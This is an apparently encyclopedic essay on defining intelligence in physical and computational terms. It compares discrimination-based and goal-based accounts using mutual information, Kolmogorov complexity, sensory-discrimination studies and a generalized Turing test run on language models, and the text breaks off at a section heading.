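# Defining intelligence in physical and computational terms: telling differences apart, building higher-level information, and pursuing goals

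## What a definition of intelligence has to do, and the measures it can use

Intelligence is the everyday name for a group of capacities, such as learning, reasoning, grasping how things relate and solving problems. People attribute these capacities to each other, to animals and, for about as long as electronic computers have existed, to machines. No standard definition exists. Psychologists have mostly measured intelligence by comparing people with people, which is little help with an octopus, a thermostat or a chess program. A physical or computational definition uses quantities that can be measured in any physical system, whatever it is made of: how much its state reveals about its surroundings, how many bits it takes to describe the system, and how reliably it brings about some outcome.

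Physical and computational definitions of intelligence fall into two families. In the discrimination account, a system is intelligent to the extent that it responds differently to different inputs and builds higher-level information from those differences. This higher-level information is about how the differences relate, and no single signal carries it. In the goal account, a system must pursue goals to be intelligent.

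A weather-forecasting program shows why the choice matters. It takes in pressure, temperature and wind readings from thousands of stations and works out that a storm will reach the coast on Thursday, which no single barometer registers. It then does nothing about the storm, and it would run in just the same way if nobody read the forecast. On the discrimination account this program is intelligent, perhaps highly so. On the goal account it is an instrument that intelligent people use. (One can reply that the program has the goal of forecasting well, but then everything hangs on what it takes to have a goal.)

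Judgements about existing machines already depend on which definition of intelligence is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current generative systems amount to artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against five families of measurement, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions that score task performance, but not under those based on psychometric profile, level of capability or efficiency in acquiring new skills. It could not be assessed under the economic definitions without data on how much human labour the systems replace. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

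Existing definitions give some support to both the discrimination account and the goal account. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Ten of the 18 AI definitions mention goals or ends, including Legg and Hutter's own, which they elsewhere turned into a formula. None of the 18 dictionary and group definitions uses the word "goal". They refer to learning, understanding and applying knowledge, and several mention adapting to one's surroundings. Among the psychologists, N. E. Haggerty explicitly listed discrimination, R. W. Young wrote of a faculty "by which order is perceived in a situation previously considered disordered", and J. P. Das referred to planning behaviour "with an end in view". Legg and Hutter concluded that success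 at some goal is a common feature of the collection. That is true if adapting and solving problems count as pursuing goals, but a defender of the discrimination account need not accept that they do.

Recent definitions still differ on whether intelligence involves goals. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rates a system by the logarithm of its independent outputs divided by the length of its description, a ratio that includes no goal. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) requires only that a system, shown examples of a concept, produce further examples of it. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, measures how efficiently a system converts irreversible information processing into goal-directed physical work. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) lies in between, requiring structure useful for prediction, control and robustness under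 limits of energy, time and memory.

Consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be a system, is a separate matter from what the system can tell apart or bring about. Even *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, which proposes measures of both intelligence and consciousness, keeps the two measures distinct.

### Operational definitions

An operational definition specifies a measurement whose result decides whether, or how far, a term applies. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had to devise new pressure gauges because his apparatus reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone else's, at which every known gauge broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he concluded in 1927 that by a concept we mean nothing more than a set of operations. Length measured with a metre stick and length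 measured by the travel time of light are then, strictly, two concepts. Physicists may use one word for both only because the two methods give the same numbers wherever both work.

Psychologists took this up more eagerly than Bridgman liked. Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. His student Stanley Smith Stevens declared that, for scientific purposes, to experience is "to react discriminately". Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured hunger by the time since the last feeding. Stevens's and Tolman's procedures are precedents for the two sides of the present dispute, which are telling things apart and wanting something, but they don't settle which of the two is intelligence.

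Boring's definition also shows the problem with defining intelligence only by a measurement procedure. If intelligence is the test score, nobody can ask whether the test is a good one, because it is valid by definition. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, calls the statement circular. Bridgman later admitted that equating meanings with operations went too far, and a second generation of psychologists kept using operational definitions but treated them as provisional. The same caution applies to definitions from physics and information theory. Even if someone defines intelligence as a certain number of bits and measures them perfectly, we can still ask why those bits should count as intelligence.

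### Carnap's four criteria

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for that question called explication, which replaces a vague notion with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives Turing computability as the model of success, because it replaced the loose idea of a procedure one can follow mechanically with a precise mathematical notion. Carnap held that explications can only be more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong, and he named four criteria for judging them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies these criteria to intelligence, following an earlier adaptation by Wang.

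The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most cases where they used the old. Chen gives the failed example of defining intelligence as the time one needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and easy to test but has nothing to do with intelligence. The new concept should also be exact, which counts against the Cambridge Dictionary's "ability to understand and learn well", since "understand" needs defining as much as "intelligence" does. It should be fruitful, meaning that it appears in many general laws, as temperature does. Nobody can know this in advance, so Chen judges likely fruitfulness by whether researchers can test the definition at reasonable cost and whether the results carry over to the world outside the test. The last criterion is simplicity, which Carnap used mainly to choose between concepts that do equally well on the others.

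Chen applies this test to six definitions. Defining intelligence as IQ score is exact and has served psychology well, but it leaves out cats and infants, and a machine may score well because its training data resembled the test. Defining it as the ability to solve complex problems fails because there is no agreed measure of complexity. Without the word "complex", slime moulds that find the shortest path through a maze would qualify. Defining it as prediction does best, because the definition is simple and forecasts are easy to check, but Chen still finds it too far from ordinary use. It rates two people who foresee rain as equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, and it would make weather and earthquake forecasting systems intelligent. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the prediction.

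This brings Chen close to the goal account, but the step is weaker than it looks because it relies on similarity to ordinary use. Carnap allowed considerable departures from ordinary use when they made a concept more fruitful. In his example, people once counted whales as fish, but zoologists excluded them because a narrower concept served biology better. If "intelligent" proved more useful to science when it included forecasting programs, the oddness of calling them intelligent would be no stronger an objection than the oddness of saying a whale is not a fish. Chen's extra condition also requires an exact definition of "benefit". The forecasting program therefore counts against the discrimination account but falls well short of refuting it. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing which concept enters into more and better laws, and theorems about information, control and energy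 are relevant to that question.

Another possibility is that "intelligence" covers two different notions, as Carnap found with "probability". Some people used that word for the degree to which evidence confirms a statement, and others for the frequency of an event in the long run. No broader concept covered both, so each needed its own explication. Peter Strawson objected to explication in general, arguing that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once the language is made precise. His reply fits intelligence rather well if the word does cover two notions.

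### McCarthy's doubt

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, began his note *Defining intelligence* (1983) by remarking that a definition is not very fruitful for AI, which needs to identify particular mechanisms, such as tree search and learning from experience, and analyse them separately. He then tried to define intelligence anyway, deliberately leaving his basic terms undefined. He pointed out that physics "doesn't attempt an operational definition of charmed quark". Creatures that want to understand the world they evolved in may not have direct access to its fundamental components. Similarly, the basic terms of a theory of intelligence might relate to behaviour only as a group.

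McCarthy's remark is about one particle, and he did not deny that physicists define some quantities, such as length, by procedure. The operationalists, in the end, did not demand a procedure for everything either. Einstein told Bridgman that a physical theory need not have an operational test for each of its assertions, and Bridgman accepted that the wavefunction of quantum mechanics has only an indirect connection with laboratory work. He asked that the theoretical system connect to physical operations at some point. By that standard, a definition of intelligence may use a term such as "goal" that no instrument measures directly, as long as the definition as a whole leads to something one can measure. The lack of such an instrument is therefore a poor argument against the goal account.

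McCarthy's attempt at a definition is compatible with both accounts. He wrote that an intelligent entity understands its situation well from what it sees and hears and, assuming it has goals, decides well what to do. Successful action may demonstrate this understanding but is not the same thing. In this definition, goals matter only for deciding what to do, although his later, better-known definition is about achieving them.

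### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Defenders of both accounts use the same few measures. A bit is the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, are always enough to find it.

Entropy extends this to states that are not equally likely. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which of several states holds:

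H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of state x, and the sum runs over all the states. With eight states of probability 1/8, each contributes 3/8 of a bit, and the total is 3 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

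I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a sensor shows only whether the current state is among the first four or the last four of the eight. Four possibilities remain after a reading, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information drops to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

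This is the natural measure of how well a system tells things apart, but it has three limitations. It is symmetrical, meaning that knowing the state removes as much uncertainty about the reading as the reading removes about the state, so it cannot show which of the two is the observer. It also doesn't account for usefulness, so a bit about an approaching predator counts the same as a bit about the colour of a pebble. Finally, it depends on which states the person measuring chooses to distinguish. A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits if one distinguishes all six faces, but 1 bit if one distinguishes only odd from even.

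### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a system or an object. Unlike entropy, it does not require probabilities. A table of the products of all pairs of 8-bit numbers has 65,536 entries of 16 bits each, or 1,048,576 bits in total. A routine that multiplies by shifting and adding gives the same answers from a few hundred bits of machine code. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the table from the routine, but the table's description is thousands of times longer, and definitions such as Choi's rely on that difference in length. The comparison depends on what the descriptions include, because the routine needs a processor to run on, and a description that includes the processor is much longer.

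Kolmogorov complexity removes some of this freedom by taking the shortest description there is. For a string x and a universal computer U, one that can run any program, it is the length ℓ of the shortest program p that produces x and then halts:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because an instruction to print "01" 500,000 times fits in under 200 bits. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no such short description. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 has a complexity below n − 10. High complexity therefore indicates randomness, and no definition can simply equate it with intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* makes a similar point about physical systems, that a large random table is not intelligent merely because it contains many states.

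Switching from one universal machine to another changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string, as *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) sets out. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) traces this constant to the extra program length needed to simulate one machine on the other. The constant hardly matters for a long string, but for a short one it can be larger than the complexity itself.

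A worse difficulty for an operational definition is that no procedure computes K for every string. Finding the shortest program would require running all the shorter candidates, but some of them never halt, and there is no general way to tell which. A second argument comes from Berry's paradox, with which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) introduces the subject. If a program could compute K, a slightly longer program could search through all strings and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program so short can print. K can still be approximated from above, because every program that prints a string x sets an upper limit on the complexity of x. Compressing a file with ordinary software gives such a limit, once the length of the decompressor is added.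 A definition that uses K therefore relies on an ideal quantity that can only be estimated from above in practice.

Entropy is a property of a source that produces objects with certain probabilities, as *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) explains, while Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single object. If a computer can calculate the probabilities, the average complexity of the objects equals the source's entropy to within a constant, a theorem that *Information vs Dimension* (2024) credits to Cover, Gács and Gray. Mutual information also has a counterpart for single objects, which is the number of bits saved by producing two strings with one program instead of two. For a million random bits and an exact copy of them, this saves about a million bits. With this measure, one can ask how much a particular brain or program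 has in common with its surroundings without assigning a probability to either.

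## Intelligence as telling things apart

Alexander Bain, a nineteenth-century Scottish philosopher who wrote some of the first psychology textbooks in English, counted the sense of difference among the basic properties of intellect. In *The Senses and the Intellect*, a book he revised several times after 1855, he set two others beside it: the sense of agreement, which is noticing that things are alike, and retentiveness, or memory in the widest sense. Difference came first because Bain thought that an impression that never changes soon stops being an experience at all. We feel the warmth of a room when we come in from the cold, and an hour later we don't notice it. (William James, a generation after him, took the pursuit of ends as the mark of mind instead.)

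Bain meant a conscious sense of difference. A physical definition has to start with something an instrument can detect, so it requires only that different inputs lead to different internal states or behaviour. Almost everything meets that condition, even a stone, which is warmer in the sun than in the shade. The discrimination account therefore needs either a stricter criterion for telling things apart or a measure on which stones score low and people score high.

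### Differences that have an effect

The best-known attempt at a stricter idea comes from Gregory Bateson's *Form, Substance, and Difference* (1970). Bateson was an anthropologist who took part in the founding conferences of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. He began with maps, which show where the land changes, for example in height or vegetation. A map of a perfectly uniform territory would show only the territory's edges.

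The difference between a sheet of paper and a wooden lectern is not in the paper, the wood or the space between them, yet it can have effects. An absence can also have effects, because it differs from a presence. If you fail to write a letter, for example, you may get an angry reply. The energy for that reply comes from the food your correspondent has eaten, since a missing letter can't supply any.

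Bateson defined the elementary unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference". Something has to vary, and that variation has to change what happens in the system that receives it. For example, there are infinitely many differences in and around a piece of chalk, but almost all of them have no effect on a person who looks at it. Only the few that do affect the person count as information.

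To find out whether a difference in a system's internal state affects the rest of the system, one has to change that state and observe what follows. Suppose a car's sensor records the outside temperature on a chip that nothing in the car reads. The January record differs from the July record, but swapping one for the other while the engine is running would change nothing else in the car. If the chip were connected to the fan, the same swap would start the fan. The mutual information between the record and the weather is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the record affects the rest of the car.

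Bateson also explained where the effect gets its energy. A hammer blow supplies the energy that reaches the nail's point, whereas light striking the eye only triggers a cell, and each nerve cell along the path uses its own metabolic energy to pass the signal on. An internal energy supply is typical of living things that tell differences apart, but it can't be part of the definition. It would seem to exclude the stone, since the sun does all the work of warming it, but Bateson admitted exceptions on both sides. Mechanical tide-predicting machines, for example, compute although all their energy comes from whatever drives them, as the nail's does.

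Bateson was saying what information and mind are, which is not the same as saying what intelligence is, and his condition is easy to meet. He was happy to describe a heat engine as a sense organ that a difference in temperature triggers. A more promising idea for a definition of intelligence is his remark that differences can themselves differ. Some nerve cells fire only when two others fire at nearly the same moment. Physiologists call this summation, as if the third cell were adding up two pushes. On Bateson's description, the arrangement sorts the firings of one cell into those that the other accompanies and those that it doesn't, and neither cell's signal contains that distinction by itself. (He later made more of such combinations under the name of double description.)

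### The photodiode and the camera

The obvious measure of discrimination is the mutual information between a system's input and its internal state. It is zero if the system always ends up in the same state, and it equals the input's entropy if each possible input leads to a different state.

A photodiode is a component whose current depends on the light that falls on it, and a switch can turn that current into one of two states, on or off. If light and darkness are equally likely, the input has an entropy of 1 bit. The state removes all of this uncertainty, so the photodiode scores 1 bit. In a cellar that is dark 90% of the time, the same photodiode scores only 0.47 bits. The score depends on the surroundings as well as the device, so it doesn't measure a property of the device alone.

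A camera with a million binary pixels is a million such photodiodes side by side. It has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, and if all the corresponding images are equally likely, it scores a million bits. Real scenes lower the score because neighbouring points tend to look alike. If each pixel matches the one before it nine times out of ten, it adds only 0.47 bits, and the whole camera scores about 470,000. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi used the photodiode and the camera in an argument about consciousness, but they are at least as much of a problem for a definition of intelligence.

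This measure can rank the camera above a chess program that plays better than any human being, the opposite of how anyone would normally rank their intelligence. Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position contains at most 64 × log₂ 13, or about 237 bits. A program that takes in the position perfectly scores about 237 bits per position, while the camera, which does nothing with its image, scores up to four thousand times as much.

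Adding intelligence to the camera does not raise its score. Suppose we connect it to a program that reports whether the picture contains a cat. The report depends only on the image, so it removes no further uncertainty about the scene. The report alone carries at most 1 bit, like the photodiode's output. To recognise a cat, the program must ignore nearly all the differences between pictures of cats, but mutual information is highest when a system preserves every difference.

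Bateson's condition, that a difference must make a difference, rules out a camera that stores pictures nobody will ever open. But it doesn't distinguish a copying machine from a thinking one. If the camera is connected to a printer, each of its million pixels determines whether a dot appears on the paper, so the resulting photocopier meets the condition.

There seem to be two arguments for ranking the camera's intelligence lower than its million distinctions would suggest. The first is that no part of the camera responds to how the pixels are related. If someone sawed the chip into a million separate photodiodes and kept each in position, the image would be the same. A defender of the discrimination account would probably give this reply, since that account requires higher-level information as well as raw discrimination. Bain, who put the sense of agreement next to the sense of difference,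 would have agreed. The second argument is that the distinctions are of no use to the camera. This sounds just as natural, but "of use" means of use for something, so anyone who makes this argument has adopted the goal account or at least borrowed from it.

### Sensory discrimination in people

Psychologists have been testing a version of this idea in people since the late nineteenth century, when Francis Galton supposed that the most able people would also have the sharpest senses. If he was right, people who can tell apart two nearly equal weights or tones should also do well at school and on intelligence tests.

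The tests did badly in their first careful check. Clark Wissler, a graduate student at Columbia University, compared students' results on the college's mental and sensory tests with their marks, and published his findings in 1901. He used the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two measures have no linear relation. Among 227 students, reaction time and class standing correlated at −0.02. Marks in Latin and Greek correlated at 0.75, so the marks were not simply noise.

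Three years later Charles Spearman, later one of the founders of intelligence testing, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He tested how well children at an English village school could tell apart pitches, levels of brightness and weights, and compared the results with rankings of their cleverness in lessons and their common sense outside them. The raw correlations were moderate. But Spearman argued that measurement error hides part of any real relation, and after correcting for it he put the correspondence between general discrimination and general intelligence at about 1, meaning the two were practically the same.

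The correction is still in use. If r(xy) is the observed correlation between two measures, and r(xx) and r(yy) are their reliabilities, meaning how well each agrees with a repetition of itself, then the estimated correlation between the underlying abilities is

r(true) = r(xy) / √( r(xx) × r(yy) )

If a pitch test has a reliability of 0.5, an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.72, and the two correlate at 0.3, the corrected correlation is 0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.72) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The correction assumes that a child who was tired or guessed badly on one test did not have the same bad luck on the other, so random errors can only weaken the observed correlation. It goes wrong if the errors are not independent, for example when the same tired child takes both tests in one afternoon. It is also very sensitive to the reliabilities. If someone had estimated the pitch test's reliability at 0.2,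 an easy mistake with a couple of dozen children, the corrected correlation would have been 0.79. With small samples it can even exceed 1.

Spearman went further than correcting for chance errors by using the agreement between different tests, such as those of pitch and weight, in place of a test's agreement with itself. This removes whatever is specific to hearing or touch, along with the errors, and leaves only what the senses have in common. His claim was about this shared ability, so a weak correlation between intelligence and any single sensory test does not refute it. Wissler's result doesn't refute it either, although the correction cannot turn a correlation of −0.02 into a strong one. A better explanation for that figure is that everyone in his sample had already got into Columbia, so they probably differed less in intelligence than people in general.

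In 2004, Ian Deary and colleagues repeated Spearman's test with a similar group of schoolchildren. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates the correlation between two shared factors directly, and obtained 0.92. When they reanalysed another research team's published data on adults and adolescents, they obtained 0.68. Meyer, Lemola and Grob (2010) then tested 1,330 children aged five to ten and found a correlation of 0.78. That is strong, but it leaves almost 40 per cent of the variation in one factor unrelated to the other, and Spearman had claimed that the two coincide.

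Single tests of sensory discrimination rarely correlate with IQ above 0.2 to 0.4, so a stronger result in 2013 attracted attention. In *A Strong Interactive Link between Sensory Discriminations and Intelligence*, Melnick, Harrison and colleagues (2013) briefly showed people a striped pattern drifting left or right, and measured the shortest exposure at which they could tell the direction (the threshold). People need longer when the pattern is large, because visual neurons that respond to motion become less active when the movement fills too much of the field. This is presumably because motion over a wide area is usually background. The suppression index is the log threshold for the large pattern minus the log threshold for the small one. It correlated with IQ at 0.64 in a first group of 12 people and 0.71 in a second group of 53.

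If this were right, it would only partly support the discrimination account. People with high IQs were quicker to see the small pattern move, as Galton would have expected. But relative to their speed with the small pattern, they were worse at seeing the large one move. Melnick and colleagues concluded that what matters is processing relevant information quickly and suppressing the rest. Telling more things apart would then be a sign of intelligence only when the differences are relevant.

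The finding has not held up well. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza (2018), in *Testing the link between visual suppression and intelligence*, recruited 50 young adults and, after leaving out three influential cases, found a correlation of 0.43. With a second kind of visual suppression, in which a surrounding pattern makes a faint target harder to detect, they found practically none. They also noticed that the correlation of 0.71 fell to 0.41 once they removed everybody with an IQ above 120 from the original data. (Cutting off the top of a range lowers most correlations, so this does not convict the original study by itself.)

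Two larger studies found no positive relation. *On the relationship between spatial suppression, speed of information processing* (Troche, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reported a correlation of −0.01 among 177 young adults. That experiment used an ordinary LCD monitor, on which the suppression effect is weaker, so the equipment could have explained the result. *On the interplay of temporal resolution power and spatial suppression* (Makowski, Rammsayer and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by testing 273 people with the original software and the same kind of projector. The suppression effect was much the same as before, but its correlation with intelligence was −0.17, which is small and in the opposite direction to the earlier finding. Duje Tadin, a co-author of the 2013 study, also co-authored both of these papers. Their participants were younger on average than those in the 2013 study, which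 might explain some of the difference, although other samples of young adults had shown the positive relation. The most likely explanation, and the one Troche and colleagues preferred, is that the original samples of 12 and 53 people were too small.

Both large studies still found that people who needed less time to see which way a pattern moved, whatever its size, scored somewhat higher on intelligence tests. The correlations were between 0.16 and 0.26 in strength, which corresponds to 3 to 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Makowski and colleagues also gave four listening tasks, such as judging which of two very short intervals was longer, and the factor common to those tasks accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in general intelligence. Spearman was apparently right that what different discrimination tasks have in common is a much better guide to intelligence than any one of them.

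Even a perfect correlation of this sort would not establish a definition, partly because a third factor could affect both abilities. Tsukahara, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control*, report two large studies in which the ability to control attention fully accounted for the link between sensory discrimination and intelligence. Someone whose mind wanders will misjudge tones and also lose track of a reasoning problem. On that reading, fine discrimination is a sign of attention control, which also affects scores on intelligence tests.

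A correlation between people also depends on how those people vary. Anything they all share equally has no effect on it, however essential, and the result may not hold for other groups. An electronic tuner separates pitches that none of Spearman's children could have told apart, but we don't consider it more intelligent than they were. The human studies are evidence about how human brains differ from one another. A definition that covers octopuses and programs has to explain why discrimination should count as intelligence in them, and correlations among children at a village school can't provide that explanation.

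### An ordering by indistinguishability

A definition of intelligence can also use one system's ability to tell things apart to judge another system. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), a 30 March post from an MIT laboratory, generalizes this to any two agents A and B.

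The experiment runs as follows. A copy of B acts as the distinguisher. The experimenter tells it that it will talk either to another copy of B or to an A, with equal odds. If the partner is an A, the experimenter has told it to pretend to be a B. The distinguisher asks whatever it likes and then guesses. A counts as at least as intelligent as B, written A ≥ B, if

P(B guesses correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

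The threshold ε is the small margin by which B may do better than chance, and Mitropolsky does not specify its value. With ε = 0.05, B may be right up to 55 per cent of the time. Even at 55 per cent, B's guess carries less than 0.01 bits of information about its partner's identity, provided that both kinds of mistake are equally common.

The argument for the definition is that if B can't find any difference, A can do whatever B can do, at least as far as B can check. A is strictly more intelligent if A ≥ B holds and B ≥ A does not. Mitropolsky also sees a practical advantage over ordinary tests, whose questions and answers leak into the training data for the next models. Wide discussion of this test would only make the models better at questioning and imitating each other.

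An ordering should be transitive: if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. This needs proof because the judge in each test is a different agent, even though B can imitate C. Mitropolsky proves it only for a restricted class of "Turing agents" and a slightly modified test in which the distinguisher may consult a fresh copy of itself. A Turing agent is Turing-aware, meaning that as a distinguisher it will, with some minimum probability, ask its partner to imitate any other member of the class. It is also Turing-consistent, meaning that it behaves the same way after such a request, whatever came before.

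The proof starts with B testing A, which is pretending to be B. Now and then B asks its partner to imitate C. By consistency, A then behaves just as it would if it were pretending to be C directly. If B could tell this from its own imitation of C, it would catch A, which contradicts A ≥ B. C could not tell the two imitations apart either, because B can ask its fresh copy to play C and show it the conversation. If C reacted differently to the two imitations, B could use the difference to catch A. So to C, A's imitation is as good as B's, which is good enough because B ≥ C.

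Mitropolsky himself points out that the proof shows what B could do, whereas the definition depends on what B actually does. A second problem is his remark that any two agents are comparable, which would put all agents in a single ranking. If agents A and B each have a secret password that they share only with their own copies, each catches the other at once by asking for the password, so neither A ≥ B nor B ≥ A holds.

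Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, followed in May with a more exact theory, which promises only a partial ordering, and with the first experiments. The new theorem shows how the allowances add up. Suppose B's advantage over guessing when it tests A is at most α, and C's advantage when it tests B is at most β. B starts a nested test of C with probability at least ζ. Two further allowances cover how far B's behaviour as a mock distinguisher departs from C's own (γ) and how often A might do worse when asked to play C directly than when asked to play B playing C (δ). Then, provided that B does no worse than guessing the rest of the time, A ≥ C holds with

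ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

With α = 0.01, ζ = 0.1 and the other three at 0.02, this gives 0.16, so C might be right 66 per cent of the time. If B starts the nested test only once in fifty runs, the first term alone is 0.5 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that current language models meet these conditions.

They ran 2,160 trials with nine language models that were available in April 2026. At the strictest threshold, ε = 0, the relation was just under 60 per cent transitive. Some of the failures are probably noise. Each success rate comes from only 50 to 80 trials, so its standard error is six or seven percentage points, and at a threshold of exactly zero, small errors can reverse a verdict. Transitivity improved as the threshold rose, as it had to, because at ε = 1/2 every agent matches every other.

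To rank the models anyway, Mitropolsky and colleagues averaged how often each one fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.769, and Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, came last with 0.445. The ranking used no benchmark questions, yet it matches the order of a well-known index of benchmark results except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. However, this is a correlation across nine systems of one kind, and the lesson of the sensory studies applies to it too.

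An agent can score well as an imitator and poorly as a judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, fooling its judges 91 per cent of the time, but as a judge it was right in only 55 per cent of cases, barely better than chance. Under the definition, other agents have to match an agent only as far as it can tell them from its own kind, so a poor judge is easy to equal. If an agent always answered "this is a copy of me", it would be right exactly half the time, and anything that can hold a conversation would count as at least as intelligent, however good that agent was at mathematics.

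It also isn't clear that the judges were testing intelligence. Of the 2,817 conversations that contained a classifiable question, including some from a variant of the test, 88.5 per cent had at least one about identity, style or behaviour typical of a particular model. Only 7.2 per cent relied purely on substance such as mathematics, logic or facts. When the instructions forbade questions about identity and style, most results for the three leading models stayed about the same. The exceptions were mainly those in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. Conversation length also matters. In a small experiment in which Gemini imitated Claude, Claude was right 40 per cent of the time after one question and 90 per cent after three or more. Mitropolsky and colleagues accept that agreement with benchmarks does not prove that the test measures general intelligence. No other group seems to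 have published a trial of the test yet.

One variant lets the imitator question a specimen of its target before the test begins. This defeats the simple password trick, since the imitator can ask for the password. It also made Gemini's imitation of Claude almost undetectable, but it made other imitations worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated a few of the specimen's habits into a caricature. Another variant appoints a third agent as the judge. Transitivity is then easier to prove, because the same judge makes every comparison, but the ranking depends on which agent is the judge. Claude separated the models into clear layers, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B could not establish any ranking once the threshold was above zero.

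The ordering rests on what an agent can tell apart, but every run of the test also involves goals. The imitator has to try to pass for another agent, the target, and the distinguisher has to try to detect the imitation. The weather-forecasting program can do neither. It could still be the target if a third agent were the distinguisher, since a target only has to answer as it normally does. Another system might then prove at least as intelligent as the program by producing forecasts that the distinguisher could not tell from the program's. The program could never prove itself against another system in this way, because nobody can ask it to imitate anything.

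## What makes information higher-level

The discrimination account can rank a camera below a chess program only if it requires higher-level information as well as raw discrimination. Higher-level information can be relational or coarse-grained. Relational information is about how differences relate, as when the brain compares the images from two eyes. Coarse-grained information is about groups of detailed states, as when a thermometer gives the same reading for countless arrangements of molecules.

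### Double description

Gregory Bateson used the term double description for what one can learn by combining two accounts of the same thing, and binocular vision was his main example. Each retina receives a flat image, but the eyes are about 6.5 cm apart, so the two images differ slightly, and the brain uses the difference to judge distance. If you hold up a finger 30 cm from your face and close one eye at a time, the finger appears to jump by about 11 degrees against a wall three metres away. At 60 cm it jumps by only 5 degrees. This jump can be measured only by comparing the two images.

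A single image usually gives some hints about depth, such as shading or one object hiding part of another. Around 1960 the vision researcher Béla Julesz removed these hints by using pairs of images made of random dots. The two images were identical except for a square patch shifted slightly sideways in one of them. Either image alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees a different one, a square appears to float in front of the background or behind it.

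Mutual information makes the point exact. Take two dots, one from each image, that are black or white independently and with equal odds, and let Y be whether they match. Knowing the left dot says nothing about Y, and neither does knowing the right one. Knowing both settles it:

I(L;Y) = 0, I(R;Y) = 0, I(L,R;Y) = 1 bit

The pair of dots already contains the one bit of information about whether they match, so a device that merely stores both images has it too. In a system with depth vision, by contrast, some part responds to the match itself. An experimenter can test for this by flipping the dots. A match detector stays in the same state if both dots flip and changes state if only one does, whereas a photocopier's output changes in both cases.

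Comparisons can themselves be compared. Comparing depth readings from two moments can show that something is approaching, which neither reading shows alone. Bateson borrowed the term "logical type" from Bertrand Russell, for whom a class is of a higher type than its members. Information Philosopher's *Gregory Bateson* lists a hierarchy of such types as the last of Bateson's six criteria for a mind.

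However, being relational is not enough to make information higher-level, because almost any collection of signals contains far too many relations. For example, a circuit in a camera could detect whether the number of bright pixels in a randomly chosen thousand is odd or even. No single pixel of a random image carries that information, so the circuit would be responding to a relation, but nobody would think it made the camera more intelligent. Something therefore has to pick out the relations that matter.

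### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining a system means sorting its detailed states (microstates) into groups (macrostates) and ignoring the differences within each group. A room's temperature is a coarse-grained state because a vast number of molecular arrangements share it.

Formally, relational information is a kind of coarse-graining. The match detector sorts the four possible pairs of dots into two groups, same and different. But coarse-graining need not be relational. Sorting the readings of one thermometer into "warm" and "cold" involves no relation between signals. Both kinds of information therefore require choosing a grouping, and there are many to choose from. Jansma and Hoel (2025) point out in *Engineering Emergence* that a system with four states has 15 possible groupings and one with eight has 4,140. They call most groupings junk, and ask what one would learn by lumping together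 random parts of a computer.

However microstates are grouped, the macrostate can never carry more information about a third thing than the microstate does, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. One theory claims that coarse-graining can still be more than a convenience, despite this limit.

### Effective information

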